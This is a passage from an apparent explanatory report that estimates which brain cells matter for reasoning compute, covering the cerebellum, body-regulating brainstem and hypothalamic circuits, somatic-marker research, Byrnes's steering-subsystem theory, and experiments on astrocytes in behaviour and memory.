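The published cases may not be typical either. Someone with no cerebellum and few symptoms might never have a brain scan, and missing such people would make the condition look more harmful than it is. But a report that a patient seemed normal is weak evidence of normal function if nobody tested her carefully.

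These cases also do not show what the cerebellum does in other people. In a brain that develops without one, the cortex may take on its work from the start, much as the occipital cortex of people born blind takes part in reading Braille. The cases do limit how much reasoning can depend on the number of neurons. The girl lacked nearly all of her cerebellum, and therefore most of the neurons a brain normally has, yet her intellectual impairment at age 5 was mild. This is very hard to reconcile with the idea that every neuron contributes equally to intelligence.

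### Early and late damage

Young children often recover better than adults from damage to the cerebral cortex, including the loss of a hemisphere. The reverse may be true of damage to the cerebellum. Diedrichsen and colleagues propose that the cerebellum helps to set up cortical circuits during sensitive periods of childhood, after which the cortex can work largely without it. The same cerebellar damage would then have subtle effects on an adult's thinking and much more serious effects on a child's.

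The evidence from children fits this, but it does not clearly isolate the effects of cerebellar damage. Fiez and Stoodley report that more severe malformations of the cerebellum generally go with worse motor and cognitive outcomes, and that lasting impairments are common after preterm birth or treatment for a medulloblastoma, a tumour that grows in the cerebellum. But preterm birth can harm the whole brain, as can radiotherapy, which is often used to treat these tumours. A better-controlled test would be to silence the same small region of the cerebellum in young and adult animals and compare how well they later learn and solve problems.

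If the proposal is right, cerebellar neurons could be important for developing the ability to reason but do little while an adult solves a problem. They would then have to be included in an estimate of what it takes to develop a human mind, but might not belong in an estimate of what an adult uses to answer a question.

### One computation or several

In 1986, Henrietta Leiner and colleagues suggested that the newer parts of the cerebellum improve mental skills much as the older parts improve movements. Jeremy Schmahmann later called this shared operation the "universal cerebellar transform". He called the result of losing it "dysmetria of thought", by analogy with the dysmetria that makes a hand overshoot its target. The main argument for a shared operation is that the cerebellum's wiring is uniform. If a region in Crus I has the same circuit as one that controls the eyes, perhaps it does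 the same thing to different inputs.

Prediction is the most popular candidate for this operation. For movement, a forward model predicts where the hand will be. For language, an equivalent model might predict the next word from the sentence so far, so that a listener can follow speech in a noisy room. Diedrichsen and colleagues cite some evidence that the cerebellum helps form such predictions.

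They also explain why the theory is hard to test. Prediction is too general a term, since most of the brain's activity involves it in some sense. A useful theory would have to specify what the cerebellum predicts that the cortex can't predict by itself. Climbing fibres carry an error signal when the eye reflex is inaccurate and the image slips, but nobody has identified the equivalent signal for a badly chosen word. Rival theories have similar gaps. If the cerebellum's speciality is precise timing, for example, it isn't clear why it should help someone think of a verb to go with "apple".

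Diedrichsen and colleagues raise the possibility that the cerebellum performs different computations in different regions, which they call multiple functionality. They argue that the similar wiring across regions doesn't rule this out, because the same circuit could implement more than one algorithm. They also note that in the twenty years after Schmahmann named his idea, researchers made very little progress in systematically comparing general theories of the cerebellum.

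One way to study the cerebellum's role in thought would be to record from climbing fibres in the cognitive regions of an animal's cerebellum. The recordings could show whether these fibres respond when the animal wrongly predicts something that involves no movement, such as which rule applies. If they never do, the standard theory of cerebellar learning would be hard to extend from movement to thought. Another approach is to scan people as they learn a mental skill. If the cerebellum mainly helps them acquire the skill, its activity should be high early on relative to the matching part of the cortex, and then fall.

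The cerebellum's wiring may also help test theories of what it does. If each part exchanges signals with just one cortical area, as in the loops that Kelly and Strick traced, a theory needs to explain how that part adjusts the area's work. If each part combines signals from several areas, it might instead control how they communicate. *A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs* (King, Shahshahani and colleagues, 2023) compared models of these arrangements by how well they predicted cerebellar activity in new tasks. Models in which several cortical areas feed one cerebellar region did best, and the mixing was greatest in regions linked to language, working memory and social thinking. The cognitive regions therefore differ from the motor ones in more than which part of the cortex they connect to, though all of them could still perform the same computation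 on their inputs.

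## How the brainstem, hypothalamus and autonomic nerves regulate the body

The circuits that regulate the body contain less than 1% of the brain's neurons, so leaving them out of a neuron count changes the total far less than leaving out the cerebellum, which contains most of the neurons. Yet damage to a few small clusters of cells in the brainstem can stop a person thinking altogether.

### From the organs to the cortex

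Some organs can work without input from the brain. Pacemaker cells keep the heart beating. The gut wall contains a network of neurons, the enteric nervous system, which can function independently of the brain and spinal cord, according to *The Aging Enteric Nervous System*. One layer of this network mainly controls the gut's muscles, and another controls secretion and absorption.

The brain regulates the organs through two branches of the autonomic nervous system. The sympathetic branch prepares the body for exertion. Its nerves leave the spinal cord and relay signals through ganglia, most of them near the spine or in the abdomen. The parasympathetic branch mostly has the opposite effect. Its main nerve, the vagus, runs from the medulla to the heart, lungs and gut.

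The spinal cord can manage simple reflexes, such as emptying a full bladder. The medulla, just above it, contains circuits that need information from several organs at once, such as the one for swallowing. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) describes how this circuit activates dozens of muscles in sequence and adjusts them to the person's breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway.

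The hypothalamus, which sits above the brainstem, coordinates organs through hormones and behaviour. When the body is short of water, the hypothalamus triggers the release of a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, and it also makes the person thirsty. Above the hypothalamus, parts of the cortex receive signals from the organs and can prepare those organs for what is about to happen, such as a sprint.

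Some pathways from higher levels bypass the level directly below. *Molecular Mechanisms Underlying the Circadian Rhythm of Blood Pressure in Normotensive Subjects* reports, for example, that the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus sends axons directly to the spinal cord as well as to the medulla.

### How the body corrects a fall in blood pressure

When someone who has been lying down stands up, gravity pulls half a litre of blood or more into her legs and abdomen. Less blood returns to the heart, so each beat pumps less and her blood pressure falls. The correction, called the baroreflex, passes through a series of relays that *Autonomic dysfunction and hemodynamic management after acute spinal cord injury* and *Resetting of the Baroreflex Control of Sympathetic Vasomotor Activity during Natural Behaviors* describe:

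1. Nerve endings called baroreceptors respond to stretch in the walls of two arteries: the carotid sinus in the neck and the aortic arch above the heart. As the pressure falls, the walls stretch less and the endings fire less.
2. The glossopharyngeal nerve carries this signal from the neck, and the vagus nerve carries it from the aorta. Both lead to the nucleus tractus solitarius in the medulla.
3. This nucleus normally excites two groups of neurons, and now it excites both less. One group slows the heart through the vagus nerve. These neurons lie in the nucleus ambiguus and the dorsal motor nucleus of the vagus. As they fire less, the heart speeds up.
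4. The other group, in the caudal ventrolateral medulla, inhibits neurons in the rostral ventrolateral medulla. It now inhibits them less.
5. The neurons in the rostral ventrolateral medulla are always active, which maintains the resting blood pressure. With less inhibition they fire faster, and they excite neurons in the intermediolateral column of the spinal cord.
6. Those neurons excite others in the sympathetic ganglia, whose axons release noradrenaline onto the small arteries and the heart. The arteries narrow, the heart beats faster and harder, and the pressure rises.

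The fourth step reverses the sign of the signal. Without this reversal, a weaker signal from the arteries would relax the blood vessels and make the fall in blood pressure worse.

Three quantities determine the average pressure:

**blood pressure ≈ heart rate × blood pumped per beat × resistance of the vessels**

Here is an example with invented but realistic numbers, in which standing up reduces the blood pumped per beat by 30%:

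| | Beats per minute | Litres per beat | Resistance (mmHg per litre per minute) | Pressure (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying down | 60 | 0.080 | 19 | 91 |
| Standing, before the correction | 60 | 0.056 | 19 | 64 |
| Standing, after the correction | 75 | 0.056 | 21.7 | 91 |

*Barosensory vessel mechanics and the vascular sympathetic baroreflex* notes that the heart and vessels can each regulate pressure on their own to some extent. In this example, the heart acting alone would have to speed up to about 86 beats per minute, while the vessels acting alone would have to narrow enough to raise resistance by 43%.

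The vagus nerve can change the heart rate within about a second, while the blood vessels take several seconds to narrow. The baroreceptor reflex also begins only once the blood pressure has changed. *Glutamate and GABA in Vestibulo-Sympathetic Pathway Neurons* describes a faster route. When the head moves, signals from the balance organs of the inner ear reach the same parts of the medulla, so the vessels can begin to adjust before the baroreceptors respond.

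Higher brain regions can change the pressure that the reflex maintains. During exercise, blood pressure and heart rate rise together, which could not happen if the reflex always returned the pressure to its resting value. Mental arithmetic also raises blood pressure slightly, probably because these circuits respond to effort or stress. Two equally hard sums with different answers should therefore have much the same effect. The reflex fails the test for counting a circuit as part of reasoning because its signals don't depend on the content of the problem.

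### Breathing and temperature

A cluster of neurons in the medulla called the preBötzinger complex generates the rhythm of breathing. In rodents it has only a few thousand neurons. It drives the motor neurons in the neck part of the spinal cord that make the diaphragm contract. Other neurons in the medulla respond to carbon dioxide in the blood and speed up breathing when it rises. The cortex can override the rhythm for a while, such as when someone speaks or holds their breath.

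The preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, controls body temperature. Its neurons receive signals from sensors in the skin and respond to the brain's own temperature. In the cold, they stop inhibiting cells lower down, which then narrow the blood vessels in the skin, make fat produce more heat and make the muscles shiver. During an infection, a chemical called prostaglandin E2 acts on the preoptic area and raises the temperature the body maintains, so someone with a rising fever can shiver even though she is already warm.

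### How many neurons regulate the body

Only some of the 0.7 billion neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum regulate the body. According to *All brains are made of this*, these 0.7 billion include the neurons of the striatum, which helps select actions and learn from rewards. They also include the neurons of the thalamus, much of which exchanges signals with the cortex.

There seems to be no published neuron count for the whole human hypothalamus, but its volume of roughly 4 cubic centimetres allows an estimate. If its neurons were as densely packed as the average for the remainder, it would have about 25 million. *Stereological Analysis of Neuron, Glial and Endothelial Cell Numbers* (García-Amado and Prensa, 2012) reports on the amygdala, a nearby structure important for fear and other emotions. In seven people, it had an average of 15.3 million neurons in 956 cubic millimetres. At that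 density, the hypothalamus would have about 65 million.

Individual nuclei in the hypothalamus are tiny. *Possible effects of melatonin and omega-3 on the obesity-related hypothalamic nuclei* reports that three nuclei that help control appetite and weight averaged about 24,000, 38,000 and 20,000 neurons in untreated rats.

The spinal cord and the gut have more neurons than the hypothalamus. Earlier estimates for the human spinal cord ranged from 13.5 million to a billion neurons, but counts with both the fractionator and stereology now give about 200 million. For the gut, *Mycotoxins and the Enteric Nervous System* repeats an older estimate of 200 to 500 million. *How big is the little brain in the gut?* reports 168 million, based on direct measurements of neuron density in human tissue. That is the better estimate, though it relies on gut dimensions taken from other publications.

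| Structure | Neurons | Part of the 86 billion? | Size relative to the 86 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the cortex and cerebellum | 700 million | Yes | 0.8% |
| Hypothalamus alone | roughly 25–65 million | Yes | 0.03–0.08% |
| Spinal cord | about 200 million | No | 0.2% |
| Gut | 168 million | No | 0.2% |

Even if every neuron in the first row served only the body, subtracting them would reduce the total by 0.7 billion, from 86.1 to 85.4 billion. Goriely's range of 61 to 99 billion for the whole brain spans more than fifty times that number. The correction matters a little more after excluding the cerebellum, because 0.7 billion is about 4% of the remaining 17 billion.

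Parts of the cortex also regulate the body, but including them adds relatively few neurons to the total. The insula, one of the main cortical areas that receive signals from the organs, has about 0.2 billion neurons, according to figures from Ribeiro and colleagues.

Neurons that regulate the body could add more to an estimate of the brain's compute than their number suggests, because some of them fire constantly. If each of these 0.7 billion neurons produced ten times as many synaptic events as an average cortical neuron, together they would count as 7 billion cortical neurons. Removing them from a total that also included the cortex's 16 billion neurons would lower it by about 30%, which is still negligible in an estimate that spans a factor of 10,000.

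### Arousal

A small group of neurons can have a large effect if its axons reach most of the brain. The human locus coeruleus, a nucleus in the upper brainstem, has perhaps 50,000 neurons. Their axons release noradrenaline through nearly all of the cortex, as well as in the cerebellum and spinal cord. The neurons fire steadily while an animal is awake, more slowly in deep sleep and hardly at all in dreaming sleep.

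Noradrenaline mostly changes how neurons respond to other signals. For example, it can make a cortical neuron respond more strongly to a clear input while reducing its background firing. It also acts on astrocytes. Other nuclei in the brainstem, hypothalamus and base of the forebrain release chemicals such as serotonin, histamine and acetylcholine over similarly wide areas.

In 1949, Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun showed that activity in the cortex depends on the brainstem. When they electrically stimulated the core of the brainstem in lightly anaesthetised cats, the large, slow waves in the cortex were replaced by the small, fast ones typical of an alert animal.

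Damage to this region can cause coma. In 2016, David Fischer and colleagues compared 12 people in comas caused by brainstem injuries with 24 whose brainstem injuries hadn't caused a coma. Ten of the 12 had damage to one small area of the upper pons, but only one of the 24 did. The area is close to the locus coeruleus, but losing the locus coeruleus alone doesn't seem to cause coma. Rats without it still wake and sleep much as usual, whereas rats become unresponsive if the cells around the neighbouring parabrachial nucleus are destroyed. People with Alzheimer's disease also remain awake, although Chen and Macosko describe the locus coeruleus as one of the first places where the disease kills neurons.

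Breathing affects arousal too. In 2017, Kevin Yackle and colleagues destroyed fewer than 200 neurons in the preBötzinger complex of mice. The mice still breathed but became unusually calm. Those neurons normally excite the locus coeruleus, which may be one reason slow breathing is relaxing.

Coma shows that reasoning depends on the arousal nuclei, but not that they do any reasoning themselves. A computer likewise depends on its power supply, which does none of the arithmetic. The comparison isn't exact, because the locus coeruleus also fires in short bursts when something surprising or important happens, and these may affect what a person attends to and remembers. Some of its signals therefore depend on the problem the person is working on. But its few tens of thousands of neurons broadcast much the same signal everywhere, so they can't carry many details of the problem, and simulating them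 would take little computing power.

### Bodily signals and decisions

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that bodily reactions also help people make decisions. Under his somatic marker hypothesis, people associate their options with the reactions they had to earlier outcomes. When a similar choice comes up, the reaction returns, perhaps as a faster heartbeat or sweating palms, and steers them away from bad options before they have worked out the consequences. Damasio developed the idea to explain why some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, just above the eyes, made disastrous decisions about money and work despite normal scores on intelligence tests.

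In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced a test of this, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. A player starts with $2,000 of play money and draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how the decks differ:

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
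| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tended to move from the bad decks, A and B, to C and D as the game went on, while the patients kept returning to A and B. A 1997 experiment also measured sweating through the electrical conductance of the skin. Healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat before drawing from them, when they still couldn't explain what was wrong with those decks. The patients never developed this sweating response, and some still chose badly after they had worked out which decks were bad.

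Later experiments found simpler explanations for much of this. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked players more specific questions and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. The original interviews may therefore have missed what players consciously knew. In 2002, Sabrina Tomb and colleagues changed the decks so that the good ones had the larger wins and losses. Players sweated more before drawing from the good decks, which suggests that sweating reflects how much is at stake rather than which choice is bad.

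Another possible explanation for the patients' poor choices is that they had trouble changing a learned preference, which needn't involve the body. The bad decks pay well at first, so a player has to abandon an early preference for them. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the bad decks produced losses from the start, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people.

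The most direct test is to study people whose brains receive fewer signals from the body. In 2001, Naomi North and Ronan O'Carroll found that people with spinal cord injuries in the neck did about as well on the task as uninjured people. This is good evidence that decisions don't require signals from the whole body. But the vagus nerve doesn't pass through the spinal cord, so these people's brains still received signals from the heart and gut. Damasio also allows for an "as-if" loop, in which the brain simulates a bodily reaction without producing it. That could explain normal performance after almost any injury, but it makes the hypothesis much harder to refute. It also means that the body may not contribute to these decisions at all.

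More recent research examines interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. Barnaby Dunn and colleagues reported in 2010 that people who were better at counting their own heartbeats relied more on their bodily reactions in a card game. Their choices were better when those reactions favoured the good decks and worse when they favoured the bad ones. In 2016, Narayanan Kandasamy and colleagues found that 18 financial traders in London counted their heartbeats more accurately than other people, and that the more accurate traders had made more money.

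Both studies relied on heartbeat counting, which is a questionable measure because someone who knows their usual pulse can give a good answer without feeling any beats. In 2018, Olivier Desmedt and colleagues told people to count only the beats they felt, and the counts fell by about half. The traders were also a small group, and people who do well under pressure might differ from others in many ways.

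An experiment in mice gives better evidence that the body can influence behaviour. In 2023, Brian Hsueh and colleagues used pulses of light to make the hearts of genetically modified mice race. The mice became more cautious in risky situations, such as when pressing a lever for water sometimes gave them a shock. Silencing part of the insula, a region of the cortex, weakened the effect. A racing heart can therefore act through the cortex to change how willing an animal is to take risks, but there is no comparable evidence that signals from the heart help anyone to follow an argument or do a sum.

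### A learning part and a steering part

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a more general theory of how a small part of the brain can influence the rest. He divides the brain into a "learning subsystem" and a "steering subsystem". The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which he thinks learn from scratch, meaning that their output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful through experience. Adam Marblestone, who describes the theory favourably in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, compares the learning subsystem to an artificial neural network.

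The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution has specified its circuits directly. The subsystem regulates the body and supplies the drives and reward signals that train the learning subsystem. For example, a squirrel's brainstem might signal a reward for burying nuts, and a person's might signal one for gaining others' respect. On this view, all motivation, including curiosity and compassion, ultimately comes from the steering subsystem.

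Byrnes estimates that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, with about 80% in the cortex and striatum and 10% in the cerebellum. The steering subsystem has an even smaller share of the brain's neurons than of its volume, at less than 1%.

The theory explains why the brain processes some sensory information twice. Mice run for cover when a dark shape expands overhead, as a diving bird would appear to do. Byrnes argues that genes could not connect this response to the visual cortex, because learning affects which cortical neurons come to represent such a shape. The brainstem therefore needs its own simpler visual system, and it has one in the superior colliculus.

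He also argues from the wiring of the cerebellum. Each granule cell seems to combine signals from nearby mossy fibres more or less at random, so genes can't specify in advance what its output will mean, and the Purkinje cells have to learn how to use it.

Chen and Macosko add evidence from recent atlases of the mouse brain, which classify neurons by the genes they use. The cortex and cerebellum have most of the neurons but relatively few types. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons but many more types, often found in only one small nucleus. This would be expected if the learning regions grew by copying a general-purpose circuit, while the steering regions gained a new circuit for each new task. However, the paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes in it for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing. So although the atlases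 are independent evidence for the difference in cell types, the paper isn't independent support for his interpretation. The many cell types could also reflect the variety of reflexes and organs that these regions control, whether or not they train the cortex.

Other neuroscientists give genes a larger role. SelfAwarePatterns' *Machine learning and the need for innate foundations* (2019) quotes Anthony Zador's argument that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms, and that the genome gives animals highly structured brain connections at birth. Byrnes can accept much of this, since he attributes innate behaviour to the steering subsystem and agrees that genes specify the cortex's layout and learning rules. The disagreement is about whether genes also set the detailed connections within the cortex.

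Some evidence suggests that genes specify useful responses. Neurons in the visual cortex of young animals respond to lines at particular angles even if the animals have never opened their eyes. But waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open, and the cortex may learn from these. Disrupting the waves disturbs the development of the visual cortex. If learning can begin before birth, we can't conclude from a useful response in a newborn that genes specified it, which makes the hypothesis harder to test.

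Another objection is that some drives may not come from the steering subsystem. Curiosity, for example, might depend on how well the cortex predicts what happens next, and the cortex would have to supply that information. Byrnes agrees that the brainstem uses signals from the cortex to calculate rewards, and that the choice of which side to credit is partly arbitrary. His division is therefore more useful as a description of two kinds of work than as a precise anatomical boundary.

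If he is broadly right, the steering subsystem is essential for developing a human mind and for deciding what to think about, but it does little of the thinking and would add almost nothing to an estimate of the brain's compute. It could still be hard to reproduce, because someone would have to work out what hundreds of specialised circuits do, and the number of operations they perform doesn't indicate how hard that would be.

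## What experiments show about astrocytes in memory and behaviour

Neuron counts leave out astrocytes, each of which contacts many synapses. *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024) puts the number at about 100,000, and *Astrocyte-Mediated Plasticity* (Yamamoto and Takano, 2025) puts it at up to a million. For a long time, researchers could show little more than that astrocytes respond to neurons, but they can now raise or lower particular signals inside astrocytes in living animals and see whether behaviour changes.

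### Upkeep

Much of what astrocytes do keeps synapses working. When a neuron releases glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, nearby astrocytes absorb it within milliseconds. If the glutamate stayed in the synapse, it would keep exciting the receiving cell and could eventually kill it. The review *ASTROGLIA* describes how astrocytes convert the glutamate to glutamine and return this to the neurons, which can turn it back into glutamate.

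Neurons release potassium when they spike, and a build-up would make nearby neurons too excitable. Astrocytes take up the potassium and spread it among themselves. They also supply neurons with lactate, a fuel.

Astrocytes can affect whether a memory forms simply by keeping neurons supplied. According to *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior*, noradrenaline makes astrocytes in the hippocampus, a structure important for remembering places and events, release lactate that supports neurons during memory formation. An animal without this lactate might fail to learn even if its astrocytes processed no information. Poisoning astrocytes and finding that memory suffers would therefore reveal little about whether they process information. Better experiments change one signal in astrocytes and check that the surrounding neurons still work.

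### How astrocytes signal

Astrocytes have receptors for many of the transmitters that neurons release, including glutamate, noradrenaline and acetylcholine. *Comparative assessment of the effects of DREADDs and endogenously expressed GPCRs* and *Novel astrocyte targets* describe the first steps of the usual sequence:

1. A transmitter binds to a receptor on the astrocyte's surface. This splits a protein on the inner side of the membrane, and the pieces set off chemical reactions in the cell.
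2. In one common pathway, the reactions produce a molecule called IP₃, which opens channels in the cell's internal calcium stores. Other receptors act through a different internal messenger, cyclic AMP.
3. Calcium rises, either in a tiny part of one branch or throughout the cell.
4. The calcium may make the astrocyte release transmitters of its own, a process called gliotransmission.

This is slow compared with a synapse, which transmits in milliseconds. Yamamoto and Takano report that the smallest calcium rises take hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, and larger ones take seconds to minutes. An astrocyte can't keep up with individual spikes, but it might respond to how long or how intensely neurons have been firing. In an experiment by Ana Covelo and Alfonso Araque, brief stimulation of neurons made astrocytes release glutamate, which temporarily strengthened synapses. Longer, faster stimulation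 strengthened the synapses and then weakened them, because the astrocytes also released ATP. ATP, the cell's energy carrier, acts as a transmitter outside cells, where enzymes also convert it to adenosine, which reduces the amount of transmitter that neurons release.

A third substance, D-serine, helps glutamate activate a type of receptor that synapses need in order to strengthen during learning.

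Tiny pores called gap junctions connect neighbouring astrocytes, so calcium signals and small molecules can pass from one to the next. They also connect the thin sheets, or leaflets, at the ends of an astrocyte's branches. These leaflets wrap about 90% of excitatory synapses in clusters and about 10% individually, which suggests that astrocytes usually adjust synapses in groups. Cooper and colleagues reported in 2026 that astrocytes form long-range networks in the mouse brain. The anatomy of these networks shows where signals could travel, but to show that the signals affect behaviour, researchers would have to block a route without disturbing the neurons along it.

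### Do astrocytes release transmitters naturally?

Neuroscientists agree that calcium rises in astrocytes, but they disagree about whether the rise causes astrocytes to release transmitters in a healthy brain or does so mainly when an experimenter forces it.

Some of the strongest evidence against natural release is genetic. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes* describes experiments in which researchers gave mouse astrocytes a foreign receptor and used it to raise their calcium. This did not noticeably change excitatory transmission in slices of the hippocampus, and neither did deleting IP₃R2, a channel that astrocytes need for large calcium rises. Yamamoto and Takano add that mice without this channel behave largely normally and that their synapses can still strengthen.

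Defenders of gliotransmission reply that small calcium rises in the finest branches survive without IP₃R2, and that mice born without it may compensate. How experimenters raise calcium also matters. In one study, astrocytes released glutamate when calcium was freed directly inside them, but not when the foreign receptor was activated. Sceptics can fairly answer that a sudden, large rise in calcium may be nothing like what happens naturally.

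Researchers also have difficulty telling which cell released a transmitter, because neurons release glutamate and ATP too. Pankratov and Lalo (2015), in *Role for astroglial α1-adrenoreceptors in gliotransmission and control of synaptic plasticity*, activated noradrenaline receptors in slices of neocortex and recorded a burst of ATP-driven currents in nearby neurons. They inhibited these currents by filling astrocytes with part of the tetanus toxin, which stops cells from releasing the contents of vesicles, the small packets that hold transmitter. This is good evidence that the ATP came from astrocytes, but it doesn't show that the same thing happens in a behaving animal.

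*Potential and Realized Impact of Astroglia Ca2+ Dynamics on Circuit Function* proposes a stricter standard, which requires researchers to record calcium in the astrocytes of an awake, behaving animal, reduce the calcium response by deleting a gene only in astrocytes, and show that the reduction changes the circuit or the behaviour. Experiments on zebrafish come close to meeting this standard.

### Giving up in zebrafish

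In 2019, Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues held young zebrafish in place in front of a virtual-reality display that moved in response to their swimming. When the display stopped responding, so that swimming seemed to get them nowhere, the fish thrashed harder and then gave up.

The team was looking for neurons that caused the fish to stop. According to Janelia Research Campus, where they worked, the clearest signal came from radial astrocytes, fish glia that resemble mammalian astrocytes. The researchers used a laser to kill the radial astrocytes that were consistently active when fish gave up. Fish without these cells struggled much longer than fish that still had them. In other fish, the team activated the astrocytes artificially. These fish stopped swimming even when the display was working and were passive more than half the time, whereas normal fish rarely paused.

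Mu compares the astrocytes to a counter. Neurons activate the astrocytes each time an attempt fails, and once the astrocytes' activity passes a threshold, they activate other neurons that suppress swimming.

*Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (Chen, Duque and colleagues, 2025) shows how the signal gets from astrocytes to neurons. When swimming fails, certain neurons release noradrenaline, which first makes the fish swim harder and then makes it passive for tens of seconds. A drug that blocks α1 noradrenaline receptors prevented the calcium rise in astrocytes and reduced passivity, but left the initial burst of effort intact. A drug that blocks β receptors mainly reduced that burst.

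The calcium rise causes the astrocytes to release ATP. Enzymes outside the cells convert the ATP to adenosine, which excites neurons in the medulla that suppress swimming. When the team blocked one of the enzymes, the fish became less passive. Caffeine, which blocks adenosine receptors, also made them less passive.

Two experiments tested where the ATP came from. In the first, activating the astrocytes raised ATP even when a drug had silenced the neurons. In the second, the researchers bred fish with an extra calcium pump only in their astrocytes. During futile swimming, these fish produced less ATP and stayed passive for less time, but they otherwise behaved like their siblings.

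These experiments are strong evidence that astrocytes release ATP naturally, at least in this animal and situation. They don't show that astrocytes naturally release glutamate or D-serine, or that astrocytes can act on one synapse at a time.

The fish experiments show glia performing a simple computation, since the astrocytes add up failures and trigger a change in behaviour. But the total is a single quantity, and calcium and ATP rise throughout the hindbrain, so the signal carries little information about what the fish was trying to do.

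### Noradrenaline in the mouse hippocampus

In a 2025 paper published alongside the zebrafish study in *Science*, Lefton and colleagues examined a similar pathway in slices of mouse hippocampus, where noradrenaline weakens synapses. Neuroscientists had generally assumed that noradrenaline does this by acting on neurons.

Lefton and colleagues deleted the gene for the relevant receptor from neurons, and noradrenaline still weakened the synapses. When they deleted it from astrocytes, noradrenaline had no effect. The synapses in those slices still responded to adenosine, so they had not stopped working.

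Leftover receptors are unlikely to explain why the effect persisted after the gene was deleted in neurons. The deletion was incomplete, reducing the amount of intact gene by only 46% in the treated neurons, but the reduction was even smaller in the treated astrocytes, at 37%, and there the effect vanished.

Adding noradrenaline to a dish only crudely imitates natural release, so the team also used light to stimulate noradrenaline-releasing axons once per second, at the low end of their natural firing rate. The synapses weakened modestly within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes after the light went off. Astrocytes seem necessary for this effect of noradrenaline at these synapses, but the experiment didn't test memory, and noradrenaline may still act directly on neurons elsewhere.

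### What it would mean for astrocytes to hold a memory

Researchers call the physical trace of a memory an engram. To find one, they usually tag cells in which a gene called *Fos* switches on during learning, a sign of recent activity. *Are parts of the memory trace found in the 'astroengram?'* (Brzostowicki, 2026) describes two experiments in mice that gave evidence that neurons hold engrams. In 2009, Sheena Josselyn's group destroyed neurons that had become active during fear learning, and the memory disappeared. Destroying a similar number of random neurons had no effect. In 2012, Steve Ramirez and colleagues reactivated neurons linked to a fear memory, and the mice froze, a sign of fear, in a place where they had never had a shock.

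Claims about astrocytes and memory come in three strengths, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Astrocytes are necessary for a memory | Recall fails when an astrocyte signal is missing | Poor upkeep, or a change in mood or alertness |
| Astrocytes modulate a memory | Changing the signal makes the memory stronger, weaker or less precise | A general change in fear or motivation |
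| Astrocytes store part of a memory | Particular astrocytes keep a lasting change that differs between memories, and recall depends on it | The astrocytes act on neurons that store the memory |

An astrocyte could be necessary for a memory without storing any of it, much as the brainstem's arousal nuclei are necessary for reasoning but may not carry out any of it.

### Reactivating tagged astrocytes

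Michael Williamson, Benjamin Deneen and colleagues published the closest equivalent to Ramirez's experiment in 2024. *Recent optical approaches for anatomical and functional dissection of neuron–astrocyte circuitry* explains their method. They injected a virus into the hippocampus of mice engineered so that a cell would be tagged only if it was an astrocyte with an active *Fos* gene. They then gave the mice shocks in a chamber. The tagged astrocytes had larger and longer calcium signals afterwards, and they interacted more with engram neurons than with other neurons.

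Days later, the team reactivated the tagged astrocytes while the mice were in a room where they had never received a shock, and the mice froze. Deleting the gene NFIA from the tagged astrocytes impaired recall.

The deletion suggests that something in these astrocytes is necessary for normal recall. Reactivating them can trigger behaviour that looks like recall, but this doesn't show that they store the memory. If they mostly contact engram neurons, whatever they release will mostly affect neurons that already hold the memory.

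It is also unclear what the tag marks. In *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory* (2025), Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues let mice get used to a chamber for three days before giving them shocks there. Training then produced hardly any *Fos* in astrocytes, whereas in mice new to the chamber it produced *Fos* in astrocytes across much of the brain, including the hippocampus. Some of the astrocytes that Williamson's team tagged may therefore have responded to a new place rather than to learning that it was dangerous.

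### A trace that lasts for days

Dewa and colleagues found that astrocytes responded mainly when mice remembered the shocks. The day after training, they put the mice back in the chamber, and *Fos* rose in astrocytes in several regions, particularly the amygdala. Their method tagged more than 30 times as many astrocytes at recall as at training. Mice that spent the second day in their home cage showed no increase, so the rise at recall wasn't a delayed effect of the shocks.

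Many astrocytes switched on *Fos* when the researchers artificially stimulated neurons in the amygdala and the locus coeruleus, the brainstem's main source of noradrenaline, together. Few did when the researchers stimulated only one of the two regions.

Astrocytes seem to respond much more at recall than during training because they have become more sensitive. Both groups of neurons are active at both times, so their activity doesn't explain the difference. After training, astrocytes gradually made more of two types of noradrenaline receptor. The combined increase in these receptors and the number of astrocytes that responded to recall both peaked after one day and then declined. Deleting either receptor from astrocytes reduced the number that responded.

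To test whether this affects memory, the team blocked receptor signalling only in the amygdala astrocytes tagged at the first recall. At the second recall, mice with the blocker froze less than before, while control mice with an inactive version froze as much as before.

Giving mouse astrocytes extra β1 receptors roughly tripled the number of astrocytes that responded. After weak training with a single shock, these mice froze as much as controls in the first recall test but more in the second. After stronger training, they also froze more in a different chamber, which suggests that the memory had become less precise. The extra receptors didn't change how the mice explored an open arena, so general anxiety probably doesn't explain the extra freezing.

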